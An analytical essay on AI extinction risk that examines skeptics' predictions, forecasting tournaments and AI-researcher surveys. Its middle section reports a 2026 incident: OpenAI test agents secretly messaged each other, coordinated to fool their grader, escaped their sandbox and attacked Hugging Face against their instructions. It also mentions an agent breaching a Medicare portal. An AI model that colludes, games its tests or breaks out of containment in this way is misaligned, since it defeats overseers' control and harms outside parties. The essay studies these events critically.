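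Philip Ball makes a subtler complaint, which neither the experiments nor the bills address. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he objects less to the probabilities than to who sets the terms of the discussion. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a risk above 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks that journalists treat people from the industry as oracles, whether they predict wonders or doom, and leave out their critics. He may well be right about journalists, and that would be a good reason to ask a wider range of people how large the risk is.

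### Arguments that doom is nearly certain

Yudkowsky and Soares state their conclusion about superintelligence without qualification in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That conclusion depends on four steps: the makers of a superintelligence fail to give it the goals they intend, its actual goals are incompatible with human survival, it wins the resulting conflict, and no earlier failure gives people the chance to stop. If each step is 90% likely, given the ones before it, the conclusion is about 66% likely. For the conclusion to be 95% likely, each step would have to be nearly 99% likely.

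The skeptics' arguments are strong enough to make near-certainty of catastrophe hard to defend. Training on human writing might give a machine tolerable values. A superintelligence might need people to run its factories for decades, or a frightening accident might persuade governments to act. Doubting each of these possibilities isn't enough to justify putting them all at around 1%. The orthogonality thesis, that a machine could have almost any goal, doesn't make a terrible goal nearly certain.

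Pinker raised this objection in a 2023 dialogue with the writer Richard Hanania. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* quotes him saying that such reasoning adds one dubious assumption after another and "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain". He is right that long chains of reasoning are fragile, but someone ignorant about a step should give it a middling probability, and the product of a handful of middling probabilities is not negligible. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. A year later he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

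Alexander isn't close to certainty either. Pinker cites estimates from him of between one in five and one in three, so even at the high end Alexander thinks humanity will probably survive AI. According to Robbins, Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points". That is a fair criticism of their precision, but imprecision doesn't make the estimated risk any lower.

Multiplying probabilities can also mislead in the skeptics' favour, since anyone can make a story look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. In 2026 a swarm of isolated AI agents broke into a company other than their developer. To do this, they had to find a way to communicate, agree on a plan, get out of their sandbox and avoid being noticed by their developer. A skeptic who gave each of these steps one chance in ten in 2025 would have put the chance of the break-in at one in ten thousand.

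## The argument from AI's limits and the record of its predictions

A popular reason for not worrying about AI is what today's systems can't do. A language model learns by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, and skeptics such as LeCun and Marcus argue that this doesn't teach it what the words are about. They think it lacks a *world model*, an internal picture of how things behave that would let it predict the results of an action, and so can't really plan. Axios reported in May 2026 that LeCun was still pointing to limits in how today's models reason. In Capacity's *Don't listen to CEOs*, he concludes that human-level AI isn't coming any time soon. If he is right, worrying about extinction now is a mistake. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes him calling Amodei "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems".

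Present failings support that conclusion only if they last and if a system that has them is fairly harmless. Skeptics' forecasts since 2019 give some idea of how long such failings last, and the break-in at Hugging Face shows how much trouble AI agents can cause despite them.

### Predictions about what language models couldn't learn

In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because everybody knows this and so nobody writes it down. By the time OpenAI released GPT-4, fourteen months later, its chatbots could easily answer questions about situations like this.

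LeCun was wrong to say that no amount of text could teach a machine that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed. The models may have seen the answer in their training text, since people had discussed his example all over the internet by then, but that doesn't explain why they also get it right for a teapot on a tray. A better defence of LeCun is that a machine that can describe a moving table can't necessarily clear one, and robots are still clumsy at housework, but that is a different claim from the one he made.

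In 2023 he gave a more mathematical reason for doubting language models. They produce text one piece at a time, and each piece has some chance of being a mistake from which the answer never recovers. If that chance is *e* and the answer has *n* pieces, the answer avoids such a mistake with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at 0.1%, an answer of 100 pieces avoids one about 90% of the time, but an answer of 5,000 pieces does so less than 1% of the time.

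The formula holds only if mistakes are independent and permanent, and models can often notice a mistake and correct it. The best evidence comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), in which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. A single agent's record often ran to many millions of pieces, and many agents worked for days. They made plenty of mistakes, but they didn't collapse into nonsense as the formula would suggest.

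When Marcus tested GPT-2 and GPT-3, they couldn't say how many trophies are on a table if you put two there and then add another. In a 2022 debate, Alexander argued that bigger models would stop making such mistakes and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 could answer the trophy question.

In his open letter to Pinker, Alexander traces Pinker's doubts back to 2019, when GPT-2 was new. In 2023 Pinker observed that chatbots still couldn't work out that somebody alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". In a passage from March of that year, quoted on Marginal Revolution, he complained that discussions of the threat were "unmoored" from "real AI", among other things. AI was changing quickly at the time, and GPT-4 came out that same month.

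Alexander chose the examples while arguing against Pinker, so they may not be typical of what Pinker has written. The remark about exponential improvement is hard to judge because it depends on what you measure; a score out of 100, for example, can't keep doubling. But Pinker cited a particular kind of blunder as evidence, and later models stopped making it.

Marcus's tests fairly showed what GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do, but it was a mistake to infer from them what larger models of the same kind would be able to do. Pinker conceded part of this in his September letter, where he admitted that he had underestimated language models. ITHome, relaying The Decoder's account of the letter, adds that many of the people driving the race to release these models come from the group that had been warning about the risks.

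A skeptic can still say that the models pass these tests without understanding anything. The skeptic may be right, but that would mean a system can pass without understanding, so a lack of understanding is little comfort to someone worried about what AI will do.

### What the skeptics got right

Marcus also made good predictions. In December 2022, three months before GPT-4 came out, he correctly predicted that it would amaze people but still make things up and reason unreliably.

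The problem was still there in August 2026. Wijk and colleagues had six days to study more than a thousand very long records, so they gave much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released OpenAI model. One copy missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. The investigators thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, although no human could have read so much in a week.

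Skeptics were also right to doubt some of the boldest forecasts. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would outdo them within five years, but hospitals are still hiring them. In 2020 Musk expected AI to be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years, but that deadline passed in 2025.

Marcus writes in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that projections of imminent AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) were "widely off the mark". He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who thinks the predictions of people who expect doom have been wrong "nearly without exception". Mock overstates this, because most forecasts of catastrophe are for a later date or have no date, so they can't be counted as failures yet. Safety researchers also expected, years in advance, that AI would find ways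 to cheat on its tasks.

Calmer forecasters have made predictions that were too high and others that were too low. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the technology, discusses one set of test problems on which the best scores stopped near 80%, lower than forecasters had expected. The author thinks either the models still couldn't solve some of the problems or the shortfall was chance, and doesn't think forecasters as a whole should change their minds much. But people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores, so a shortfall like this should count slightly against their view.

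*Hurtling through 2026* checks one person's list of things AI might manage during the year. Several systems got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July, solving even the hardest problem, which all of them had failed the year before. But no system had yet turned a one-paragraph request into a ten-hour text adventure as good as the author's favourite. Someone who had said in January that AI would soon do everything, or that it had stopped improving, would have been wrong by August.

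### A check on forecasts from 2022

It is easy to pick out the other side's worst predictions. A fairer check uses numbers that people wrote down in advance, on questions that somebody else set. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, gathered such numbers at its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters, who have proven records in earlier tournaments, and experts on the risks in question. (Narayanan and Kapoor cited the same tournament for the gap that remained between the two groups.)

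Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known by mid-2025. Four AI results surprised both groups. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to each of these results, as reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

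| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, and the four results weren't independent, because faster AI progress in general would raise every score. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four coming true, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. It is fairer to say that both groups made one large mistake about the speed of AI progress than four separate ones, and that the superforecasters' mistake was larger.

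Both groups were too optimistic about progress in clean energy, the experts more so. The experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

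The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their views on long-term risks, including extinction. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. How well someone had forecast up to 2025 was therefore almost no guide to whether they thought AI was likely to kill everyone. The comparison doesn't quite settle whether people who foresaw progress in AI were more afraid of it, because many of the 38 questions were about other subjects, such as nuclear weapons and carbon capture.

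Participants also had to guess one another's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that those who guessed best gave lower extinction risks, and suggests that they may have understood their opponents' arguments better. That's plausible, but they may only have been good at guessing what people think, and nobody knows whether that helps in predicting what AI will do.

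More of the questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack software. Each agent had to break into a program using one particular flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, and for the test it had switched off some of the safeguards that its commercial products have. The people who designed the test estimated that between 30% and 40% of the tasks were impossible, because the flaw didn't let anyone in.

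Wijk and colleagues established that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave one another messages. Over five days, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, most of them about how to cheat. Roughly 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

Investigators found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool the program marking their test. Early reports, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, said the agents were trying to steal solutions. Many did want solutions, but within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They believed the marking program would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the answer improperly. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their answers.

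The agents' instructions had forbidden other approaches, and their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was not allowed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes one agent that decided not to take part because it judged another agent's activity malicious.

LeCun blames the engineers' leaky sandbox and poor supervision, and thinks the agents did what they were designed to do. According to the Argentine news site El Destape, he concludes that incidents like this don't show that AI can act out of control.

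The part about supervision is well supported. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, describes another break-in, in which an OpenAI agent got into a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, on 18 June. OpenAI told the government on 10 September by emailing Medicare's public address. Korman argues that people who fear extinction make such failures more likely, because they think no security could contain a superintelligence and so rely entirely on making it want the right things. This is a fair criticism of anyone who neglects ordinary security for that reason, but it doesn't show that ordinary security would be enough for a much more capable system.

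Wijk and colleagues can't confirm or refute LeCun's account of the sandbox, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded how well its safeguards worked. They say the safeguards OpenAI had switched off would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, which supports his account. His claim that the agents did what they were designed to do is harder to accept, since nobody had designed them to attack another company and their instructions ruled out what they were trying to do. The essay in Breakthrough Journal gives a more convincing version, in which training had rewarded undetected cheating, so the agents did what they had learned to do rather than what anyone wanted. That is a fair description of what safety researchers mean by an alignment failure, although the essay calls the concept incoherent.

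The different explanations lead to different predictions. If poor containment is the only cause, escapes should stop at companies that seal their test environments properly, even as models become more capable. If the agents are also inclined to get around limits when a task is impossible, as the findings of Wijk and colleagues suggest, better containment will reduce escapes but not attempts, and more capable agents will find gaps that their predecessors missed. If that inclination comes from carelessly designed rewards, as the *Breakthrough* essay argues, attempts should become rarer once companies stop rewarding cheating.

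Something like the July attack was to be expected under any of these explanations, so it doesn't show which is right. Neither do the dozens of similar incidents that METR has documented across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, because those companies may share poor security, as LeCun thinks, or may train their models in similar ways. It would help to count failed attempts inside well-sealed environments as well as successful escapes. METR wants companies to log every incident and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, and people who agree with LeCun have as much reason to want that as anyone else.

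The attack also bears on whether language models can plan. One agent took over the cheating project from another, gave out hundreds of assignments and appointed recruiters, who persuaded other agents to risk failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something. During the attack, agents divided the work among themselves. For the company under attack, this was planning in every practical sense. The investigators warn that their AI assistants may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. Even so, hundreds of agents probably could not have done this much without any planning.

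The agents planned badly, though. They spent days trying to deceive a check that didn't exist, and in the period under investigation they never found a general way to fool the scoring program. Skeptics can fairly cite this as more evidence of unreliability, but an unreliable system can still be dangerous. These agents got into another company's servers partly because they had misunderstood their own test.

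In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The incident supports calling it a major warning shot, because agents knowingly broke limits together on a scale that OpenAI hadn't prepared for. The suggestion that it might be the last is a guess, and the author presents the whole piece as a personal view.

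### How far a wrong forecast weakens a claim about extinction

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford and has worked in AI for decades, has argued that we may already have something like AGI. But he told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* that extinction by AI is a "made-up risk" that comes mainly from science fiction. He didn't rule it out, but he compared its likelihood to that of aliens landing tomorrow. Kaplan may be wrong, but surprisingly fast progress in AI wouldn't show it, because his view doesn't depend on AI being weak.

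The case is different for someone who is calm because she thinks dangerous AI is far away. Suppose that in 2022 a skeptic gave a 5% chance of superintelligence by 2035 and a 10% chance that, if it arrived, it would kill everyone by that date, for a total extinction risk of 0.5%. After seeing how badly forecasters underestimated AI, she might reasonably raise the 5% to 20%, which would make the total 2%, four times higher but still low. The forecasts she got wrong were about how soon AI would become capable, so she has no reason to change the 10% because of them, though she might change it because of evidence about how AI agents behave, such as the July attack.

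Someone who feared catastrophe by 2030 because they expected AGI in 2025 should now lower their estimate of the risk by 2030, but they needn't lower their estimate for the century much.

A wrong forecast is also a reason to trust the forecaster's confidence less. LeCun said "never" about something that took little more than a year. He could still be right about extinction, and he may know more than most people about what current methods lack. But his saying that he isn't worried "at all" is less reassuring than it would be from an expert who had never made such a mistake.

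Pinker still thinks most stories of doom are preposterous. This is consistent with his admission that he underestimated language models, because his main reasons concern what intelligence is and whether it brings a desire for power. But if the models of 2026 arrived sooner than he expected, he should allow for dangerous ones arriving sooner than he now thinks. He could also help his readers by saying how much of his old confidence depended on the models staying weak.

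Even a skeptic who is right about when human-level AI will arrive hasn't shown that worry is premature. If it is twenty years away, there is time to wait if learning to control it takes five years, but people should have started already if it takes twenty-five. LeCun expects safety to develop along with the engineering, as it did with jet engines, so in his view waiting adds little risk. Anyone less sure of that needs to estimate how long the safety work will take as well as when human-level AI will arrive.

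## Claims that experts have settled the question

Few people can work out for themselves how long it will take to make AI safe, so most rely on what they hear about expert opinion. In May 2023 LeCun wrote on Twitter that almost everyone thought making superhuman AI safe was "eminently doable", and that almost no one believed doing it imperfectly would lead to doom. Huang told Ezra Klein that Hinton's estimate was "not grounded on science". Others say no serious scientist believes in the danger. We can check claims about what experts think by asking them, even though we can't yet check forecasts of extinction.

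Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, both worry about AI catastrophe, and either one is enough to refute the claim that no serious scientist does. In 2023, Hinton put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, as quoted in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

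It is just as easy to find informed people who think the arguments for AI catastrophe risk are nonsense. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls them "sci-fi" in CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) and says they appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking".

These names show that experts disagree, but not how many are on each side. Reporters tend to quote people with striking views, so they less often quote an expert who tentatively puts the risk at about 4%. Finding out what rarely quoted experts think requires a survey sent to thousands of them.

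### Two surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In its last two rounds, it emailed everyone it could reach who had recently published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. In its main question about extinction, it asks how likely progress in AI is to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

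*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers from October 2023. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026. The Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) gives the results.

| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | About 20,000 | 19,874 |
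| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Researchers included | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median answer to the main question | 5% | 10% |
| Mean answer to the main question | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share giving at least 10% | 41% to 51%, depending on the wording | 51%, all wordings combined |

The median is the middle answer, with half the researchers at or below it. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures. In the latest round, 26% of researchers put the chance at 25% or more. IFLScience confused the median with the mean when it covered the 2023 survey and reported a mean of 5%, less than a third of the actual mean.

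Both surveys asked about more than extinction. A researcher who expects humanity to survive and live comfortably under permanent machine rule would also count as expecting the outcome in the question. Retellings tend to omit that half of the question. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines of January 2024 were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

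A study may define "catastrophic" more broadly than readers assume. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changes. But a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, and one bad hurricane can cost that much, so it is a misreading to cite the study as evidence about extinction.

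LeCun's tweet was roughly right if believing in doom means thinking it more likely than not, since about three-quarters of the researchers in the latest survey round put the chance below 25%. But it would mislead many people into thinking that hardly anyone in the field considers the danger worth worrying about. About half of the researchers put the chance at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

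Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that 68% of the AI researchers they surveyed thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should progress. In the latest round of the survey, 34% favoured faster progress over the next five years, 34% favoured slower progress and 29% favoured the current pace.

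In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, only 3% named existential risk when an open question asked for their main concern. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) treats that figure as the share who worry at all. But a researcher can put the risk of extinction at 10% and still spend more time worrying about disinformation, which is already here. AI Impacts found the same order of concerns when it asked about the next thirty years. In its latest survey, 83% of researchers thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

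The latest answers were about 20 months old when AI Impacts published them, and they predate the events of 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article, describes a newer but much smaller poll. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers how plausible it was that AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30% said very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible, and 8% not at all plausible. The sample is too small for the exact shares to mean much, and a "major risk" could be far short of extinction. But if experts had agreed that the risk was zero, many more of them should have answered "not at all plausible".

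### How the wording changes the answers

AI Impacts gave each researcher one of three versions of its extinction question, chosen at random. The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists all three. The first was about AI advances in general, the second added "within the next 100 years", and the third was only about catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for the first two versions and 10% for the third.

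As a group, the researchers gave a higher figure to a catastrophe from loss of control than to any catastrophe from AI. Those answers can't all be right, because the first is one kind of the second. No individual contradicted himself, since different people answered each version of the question.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the same mistake in a 1983 paper. They asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people, and others how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, even though a flood caused by a California earthquake would also count as a flood in North America. Naming a specific cause makes an event easier to imagine, and people easily mistake that for a higher probability. The words "inability to control" may have had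 the same effect.

Questions about timing gave even odder results. In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so it is hard to see what machines would still have to learn during those 69 years. Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap exists. In the latest round the gap was still 56 years.

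Wording can matter much more than this when the probabilities are very small. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction. The typical answer was a few percent when they answered in percentages, but below one in a million when the institute gave them examples of rare events and asked for odds in the form "one in so many". The examples may have pushed people towards tiny numbers, so the second answer isn't necessarily better. But the gap shows that someone who writes "2%" may mean only that the event is unlikely.

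This is a serious problem for anyone who quotes a 5% median as though it were a measurement, but less of a problem for the claim that many researchers see a substantial risk. A quarter of the researchers in the latest round answered 25% or more, and someone who gives that answer is unlikely to mean one in a million.

The rise in the median from 5% to 10% also looks more dramatic than it was. People usually answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few change their minds. The mean rose by just two percentage points. Researchers probably became somewhat more worried between 2023 and 2024, but their fear did not double.

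### Who didn't reply

Nine in ten researchers invited to the latest survey didn't take part. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results would overstate concern in the field, and a large sample wouldn't fix that.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how strong such an effect can be. It surveyed people at a Harvard event on AI risk, using a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event began, their median answer was around 50%, ten times the figure from AI researchers in 2023. The two groups differed in other ways too, but people who attend an event about a danger are likely to be worried about it already.

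The organisers of the researchers' survey tried to prevent selection bias. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the organisers paid participants about $50. Around 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. The 15% response rate is also fairly normal for a survey of this size. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which produced the 3% figure that skeptics cite, had a response rate of 4%.

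The organisers' best evidence comes from researchers who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These researchers are unlikely to have signed up to spread alarm, yet their median was also 5%. AI Impacts is defending its own work here, but this result is hard to explain if worried volunteers produced the headline figure.

It doesn't account for people who didn't respond because they thought the survey was silly. AI Impacts knows of a few such cases, and a tiny informal poll suggested that they might make up about a tenth of non-respondents. Other gaps in the sample bias the results in the opposite direction. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did tended to give higher risk estimates.

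The claim that "no serious scientist believes this" is false even if every researcher who didn't reply to the AI Impacts survey would have answered zero, an assumption no skeptic would defend. In the latest round, about 760 researchers put the chance at 10% or more. They were nearly 4% of everyone AI Impacts wrote to, all of whom had published at the field's leading venues. The claim that *most* AI researchers see a 10% risk is much less secure, because the share among those who replied was only 51%, and correcting for even a slight bias could take it below half.

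Alexander uses the latest survey to argue that experts outside the big AI companies are "just as concerned" as those inside, which would make it hard to dismiss the warnings as marketing. The survey shows that many outsiders are concerned, but not that they are equally concerned, because the organisers think it probably includes too few people from the leading companies to represent them. AI Impacts' 2023 comparison helps somewhat, since the medians for industry and universities were both at least 5%. This is enough to rebut the claim that only people with something to sell are worried.

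### Forecasters who took months over it

Researchers take about fifteen minutes to fill in the AI Impacts survey, which covers many subjects, so a skeptic can reasonably call the results snap judgements. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament was much more careful. Participants made forecasts alone and then in teams, wrote out their reasons, read other people's, and could revise their figures over several months.

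One of the questions was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The AI experts' median was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, about one in 260. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and about 2%. (The hundredfold gap that Narayanan and Kapoor cite is between the more worried experts and the less worried superforecasters. The medians for extinction were about eightfold apart.)

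The tournament's 3% figure covers only extinction by 2100, while the 5% figure in the following year's AI Impacts survey also covers permanent disempowerment and has no deadline. A researcher could consistently give both answers, so the lower figure does not show that careful thought reduces estimates of the risk.

Arguing with the other side had little effect in the tournament, so the institute tried again with a smaller group. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues described the result in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They chose 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, and had them work through their differences for about eight weeks. The participants debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover.

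The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, leaving them more than 160-fold apart. The organisers had picked people because they disagreed, so neither median represents what experts in general think. But both groups had heard the best arguments the other could offer, so it is hard to argue that either side hadn't listened.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was independent evaluators concluding that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning whether this would happen was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap, partly because each side thought it already had a fair idea of the answer.

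When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years, the disagreement nearly disappeared. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. This outcome is much broader than extinction alone, and the period is longer, so the figures don't show that the skeptics feared extinction. But many of them expected powerful AI to cause serious trouble eventually, which the 0.12% figure alone doesn't show. They thought it would take longer and that people would have more chances to respond.

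### Who counts as an expert

The strongest complaint about the AI Impacts surveys is that they ask the wrong people. Writing papers about AI teaches people how to train a model, but not whether a pathogen could reach every island, how armies guard their weapons, or how quickly governments react to an emergency. Grace and colleagues accept much of this, saying that their respondents are experts in AI research rather than forecasting and that the answers are not a reliable guide to the truth.

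But skeptics have to apply this objection consistently. If publishing at a leading conference doesn't qualify someone to estimate the risk of extinction, then neither does winning a Turing Award, and running a chip company qualifies someone even less. LeCun's lack of worry and Hinton's alarm would then both lose their authority.

Many AI researchers also don't know the arguments they are asked to judge. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why expert estimates of the risk range from 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) to what Field describes as effectively zero (LeCun). Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for some of the same means. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with ideas like this. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers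 should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

People who worry about AI like this finding because it suggests that skeptics would change their minds if they did the reading. That may be true of some, but the skeptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study spent weeks on the arguments and barely changed their views. Worried people are also more likely to do the reading. Astrologers know more astrological terms than astronomers do, but that isn't evidence for astrology. Field's survey was also small, and it measured familiarity and concern at the same time, so it can't show which came first.

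Field's result weakens appeals to experts' lack of concern about AI risk, because an expert who has never heard an argument hasn't rejected it. Before citing a famous researcher's calm as evidence, it is worth checking whether he has answered the case for worry or never looked at it.

Superforecasters have a different qualification, but they earned it on short-term questions, and they underestimated recent AI progress even more than the experts did. Emily Bender, quoted in Prospect, wants "many different kinds of expertise" in the discussion. This seems right for extinction risk, because each step in the argument belongs to a different field. A virologist can say whether an AI's design for a pathogen would work, and a security engineer can say whether the AI could escape its sandbox. Nobody is trained in all of these fields, so anyone who estimates the overall risk is partly guessing about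 subjects outside their own.

### What can fairly be said about expert opinion

The phrase "not grounded in science" is fair if it means that no scientist has measured the risk of extinction from AI. Surveys don't measure it either. If an alarming news story led every researcher to raise their answer from 10% to 20%, the median would double but the danger would be the same. However, the phrase can also suggest that scientists have looked into the danger and found none, which the surveys contradict.

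These results just as clearly contradict the opposite claim, that experts agree AI will probably kill us. Half of the researchers in the latest survey put the chance below 10%, and the AI experts in the tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%.

Skeptics and people warning of catastrophe can both accurately cite expert opinion. A skeptic can say that superforecasters who spent months on the question put the chance of extinction by 2100 below half a percent, and that most AI researchers expect more good than harm. Someone giving a warning can say that about half of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 10% or more. A listener who hears only one side's evidence will get the wrong idea of what experts think.

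## What confident statements do to listeners

Most people who hear Huang or Hinton on the news will never see a survey of AI researchers, but they can hear how sure a speaker sounds and find out whether he has won prizes or runs a large company. Psychologists have studied how much people rely on such cues, mostly using advice on topics such as stocks, ball games and vaccines.

### Confidence as a substitute for evidence

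Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious danger, and then hears a famous researcher call the idea nonsense. She can't check his reasons, but she assumes that someone with his record has probably looked into the question and wouldn't sound so sure if he had found a danger. She concludes that there probably isn't one.

How much a researcher's dismissal of AI risk should change a listener's mind depends on what he would have said if AI were dangerous. She might start out thinking there is a 10% chance that it is, and expect him to say "nonsense" 80% of the time if AI were safe and 20% of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, hearing him say it should lower her estimate to about 3%. But if he would say it 80% of the time either way, perhaps because his company depends on it, his words are no evidence and she should stay at 10%. She usually can't tell which kind of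 speaker she is listening to, and she has the same problem with an Anthropic employee who says that AI could kill everyone.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that listeners assume a speaker's confidence is a good guide to accuracy until they learn something about the speaker's record. That assumption is often sensible, since people who sound sure about the way to the station usually know it.

Taking confidence as a sign of knowledge rewards overconfidence. In three experiments reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. His confidence made him seem more knowledgeable,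 and in the third experiment it also affected how often students thought he had been right.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested what happens when people can't find out whether an adviser is right. They asked 377 people, nearly all students, to guess strangers' weights from five photographs, and rewarded good guesses with lottery tickets. For every photograph, each person got an answer from a fictional adviser, who was either about 95% sure or only about 30% sure, and either right all five times or wrong all five times. One group learned after each photograph how close the adviser had been, a second group never learned, and a third could give up a lottery ticket to find out.

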